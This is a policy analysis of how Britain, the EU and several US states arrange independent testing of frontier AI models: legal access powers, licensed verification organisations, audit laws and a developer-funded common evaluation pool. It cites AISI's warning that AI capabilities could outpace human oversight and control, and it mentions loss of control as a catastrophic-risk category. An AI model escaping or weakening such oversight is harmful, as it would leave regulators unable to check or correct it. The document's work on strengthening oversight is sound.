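*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is that the government has no legal power to get access to models. AISI has relied on voluntary cooperation, which the committee says cannot guarantee that testers see a model before its release, that developers disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

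A legal right of access would protect AISI if a developer changed its mind about sharing its models, but it would help less if another government told developers not to share them. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country. But if such a law had been in force when the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI in autumn 2026, they would have had to choose between offending their own government and delaying a release in Britain, and some might have chosen the delay.

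Several of the other gaps also concern information. If developers had to report incidents, officials would learn about failures that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would give officials a source of information that does not need the company's consent. The committee also wants the government to have the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which AISI cannot do.

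The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator and that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called in September for a new oversight body with real powers, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

McCarty's model suggests a reason to keep a regulator separate from AISI, since developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But separation would protect this openness only if AISI kept its findings from the regulator. The regulator would then need its own testers, and would have to recruit them from the same small group of specialists.

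A law can require a developer to hand over a model on a certain date. Compelling the informal help that developers give out of goodwill, such as advice about which tools the model has learned to use, is much harder. This help makes a test informative, but officials who lack the developer's knowledge may not notice if something is left out.

The committee does not include a shortage of skilled testers among its ten gaps, but it says elsewhere in the report that AISI's access to talent needs protection and that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling people with the right skills.

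### AISI's warning to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that developers were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

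The letter shows that an institute can depend on developers for access and still issue an alarming public warning about their work. But it is a weak test of AISI's independence, because the passages Burnham read are about the whole industry and gave no single company much reason to retaliate. Burnham also said that some people in the industry had told the government it needed to intervene. A finding that one company's new model was too dangerous to release would be harder to publish.

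The letter is also relevant to the argument about CAISSI, because it shows that working closely with political leaders does not require secrecy. AISI is part of a government department, and its directors had the Prime Minister's attention, but Burnham made their warning public the day after they wrote it.

Burnham proposed four principles for international talks, including independent checks on whether developers are managing risks, possibly by experts inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Requiring independent checks does not determine who controls what evaluators publish.

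It is unclear whether Britain will pass a law. In a letter to Byrne in September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that the government was keeping all possible interventions under consideration. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thought this overstated the law. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training models in Britain would not help AISI test models trained abroad.

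### The EU's power to demand access

The European Union already has powers like those the Commons committee wants. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents and information from the developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

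These powers make a refusal expensive, but they do not supply people who know how to test a model. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, which could give the AI Office skills it cannot recruit on public salaries. The office would still need enough expertise of its own to choose these contractors well, tell them what to look for and notice a poor test. Otherwise it would replace some of its dependence on developers with dependence on contractors, who may hope to work for those developers later.

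Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Act also requires developers to share technical information with companies that build products on their models. Those companies may want to expose a model's faults, since the faults would harm their own customers. In the formal models, a regulator learns more when it can consult well-informed firms whose interests differ. However, a company that relies on one developer's model may be reluctant to complain about it publicly.

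The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin in August 2026. Even if the AI Office used these powers immediately, four months is too short to tell whether they have made oversight stricter.

### Audit laws in the United States

Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed these measures as they stood in October 2026.

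California enacted SB 813 in September. An organisation can apply to a state agency for recognition as an IVO if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any developer to hire one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says SB 813 failed, but the more recent survey lists it as law. The version AI Frontiers describes would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to volunteer. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

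Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the survey found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. If developers hire their own auditors, much will depend on whether "financially independent" covers only owning shares in the developer and doing other business with it, or also the prospect of next year's audit fee.

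Other states are experimenting more cautiously. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass their checks will get some help defending civil lawsuits. Virginia has commissioned a study. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. CAISSI would help develop the methods and standards. The bill would therefore give an important role to a centre with little money and no permanent director, in a department where the White House has already intervened. An administration that disliked an IVO's findings might be able to threaten that IVO's licence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it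 may be wise to protect the licensing body from political changes and from the limits on funding and pay that government agencies face.

The table shows which parts of the dependence each measure addresses.

| Measure | Status | Access | Staff and know-how | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; powers scheduled from August 2026 | The Commission can demand it | Commission staff and outside experts | The Commission |
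| *Guardrails for growth* | Committee report, November 2026 | A legal power in place of voluntary agreements | Calls for the government to keep and refresh its skills | Calls for independent verification |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No duty on developers to have an evaluation | The state recognises IVOs that show expertise | The developer, if it wants an evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Compulsory yearly audits from 2028 | Auditors must be competent | No licensing authority named |
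| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, July 2026 | Compulsory assessments every six months | Licensed IVOs, with methods from CAISSI | The developer, from among licensed IVOs |

Legislators also have to decide which risks evaluators should look for, and developers are trying to influence this choice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A high threshold may be sensible for a power to block a model, but it would leave even independent, skilled evaluators with little effect on more common harms.

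### The case for private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators. The government licenses these regulators and holds them responsible for achieving the safety outcomes it sets. Ball prefers a voluntary version, in which developers who join are protected from some lawsuits. Both approaches assume that officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance will soon be outdated.

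Ball gives the example of laws that applied only to models above a certain size or training cost. Developers then began adding a stage of training that taught models to reason through problems, and many of the thresholds did not cover these models even though they were among the most capable. Ball therefore thinks oversight should cover a company's practices as a whole. Private bodies could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

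Ball wrote the proposal as a fellow of Fathom, the nonprofit that later turned it into model legislation. This connection is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but its central point about expertise is plausible because AISI pays less than private employers and IVOs could avoid government pay scales.

But licensing does not increase the number of experts. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers already hire. They cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, and who worry that evaluators will all think about AI's risks in the same way. IVOs could therefore reproduce the cultural capture that Kwak found among bank regulators. If they also hired AISI's best testers, the British government would be less able to judge private evaluators' work.

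AI Frontiers mainly objects that, under most of the proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict IVO could lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Factories in Gujarat had similar power over their auditors.

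Competition among IVOs can do harm even if none of them is lenient on purpose. Suppose each IVO has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model. If their errors are independent, a developer that can try three IVOs and keep only the best result has about a 27 per cent chance of a pass. Requiring IVOs to report every assessment they begin would expose this practice. The threat of losing a licence might also make IVOs stricter, but only if the licensing body could recognise a bad assessment.

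AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to test models properly. The United States nuclear industry provides some support for this, since its insurer charges less for plants with good safety ratings. But an insurer can lose no more than it owns. If it had $10 billion and an accident caused $100 billion in damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, and its incentive to prevent the accident would be too weak. It would also need access and expertise to set its prices, and it would have few past AI disasters from which to estimate the risk.

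### Separating payment from selection

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose their evaluators. Developers would instead pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. An administrator that neither developers nor IVOs help run would choose an IVO for each assessment and pay it from the fund. A developer could then not punish an IVO for an unwelcome conclusion by refusing to hire it again.

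Existing institutions use parts of this design. American companies must pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of their auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their clinical trials, but a public agency decides whether each drug is safe. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense.

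A fund is less secure when payment is voluntary. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss a member it dislikes. But the board needs further payments from Meta to continue. Developers could similarly weaken a voluntary fund for AI evaluation by stopping their payments.

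The plan also sets aside money for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could prevent. The Gujarat experiment used repeat measurements in the same way. IVOs could not sell a developer advice on fixing the problems they found, since they might then be too lenient with a client. A certification body could also add simulated cases to evaluators' routine work without telling them. For AI, it might give them a model it knew had a dangerous ability and see whether they found that ability.

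If a developer refused to supply some information, an independent arbitrator would decide whether the evaluator needed it. This would help with disputes over trade secrets, but only after the evaluator had thought to ask for the information. Government scientists had the same problem during the attempt to close the Macondo well, because BP gave them data only on request.

The fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developers whose models they assess, but it would not make them more skilled. Its administrator would need to know which IVO was suited to a particular model, and the licensing body would need to recognise a poor test. Both would recruit from the small pool of staff that developers and the institutes already compete for. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the qualifications and standards for this work do not yet exist, and would phase in some requirements as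 methods improve.

None of these measures has been in force long enough to show whether it makes evaluators stricter. The compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028, the FRONTIER AI Act is still a bill, and no government has adopted the common fund. An older case from Michigan shows why a right to information may not be enough. When the state's Auditor General asked a state agency for data about the automated system it ran for unemployment claims, the agency did not know the system well enough to answer and had to rely on its private developers. The agency did not provide credible, complete and timely data, and this impeded later audits.
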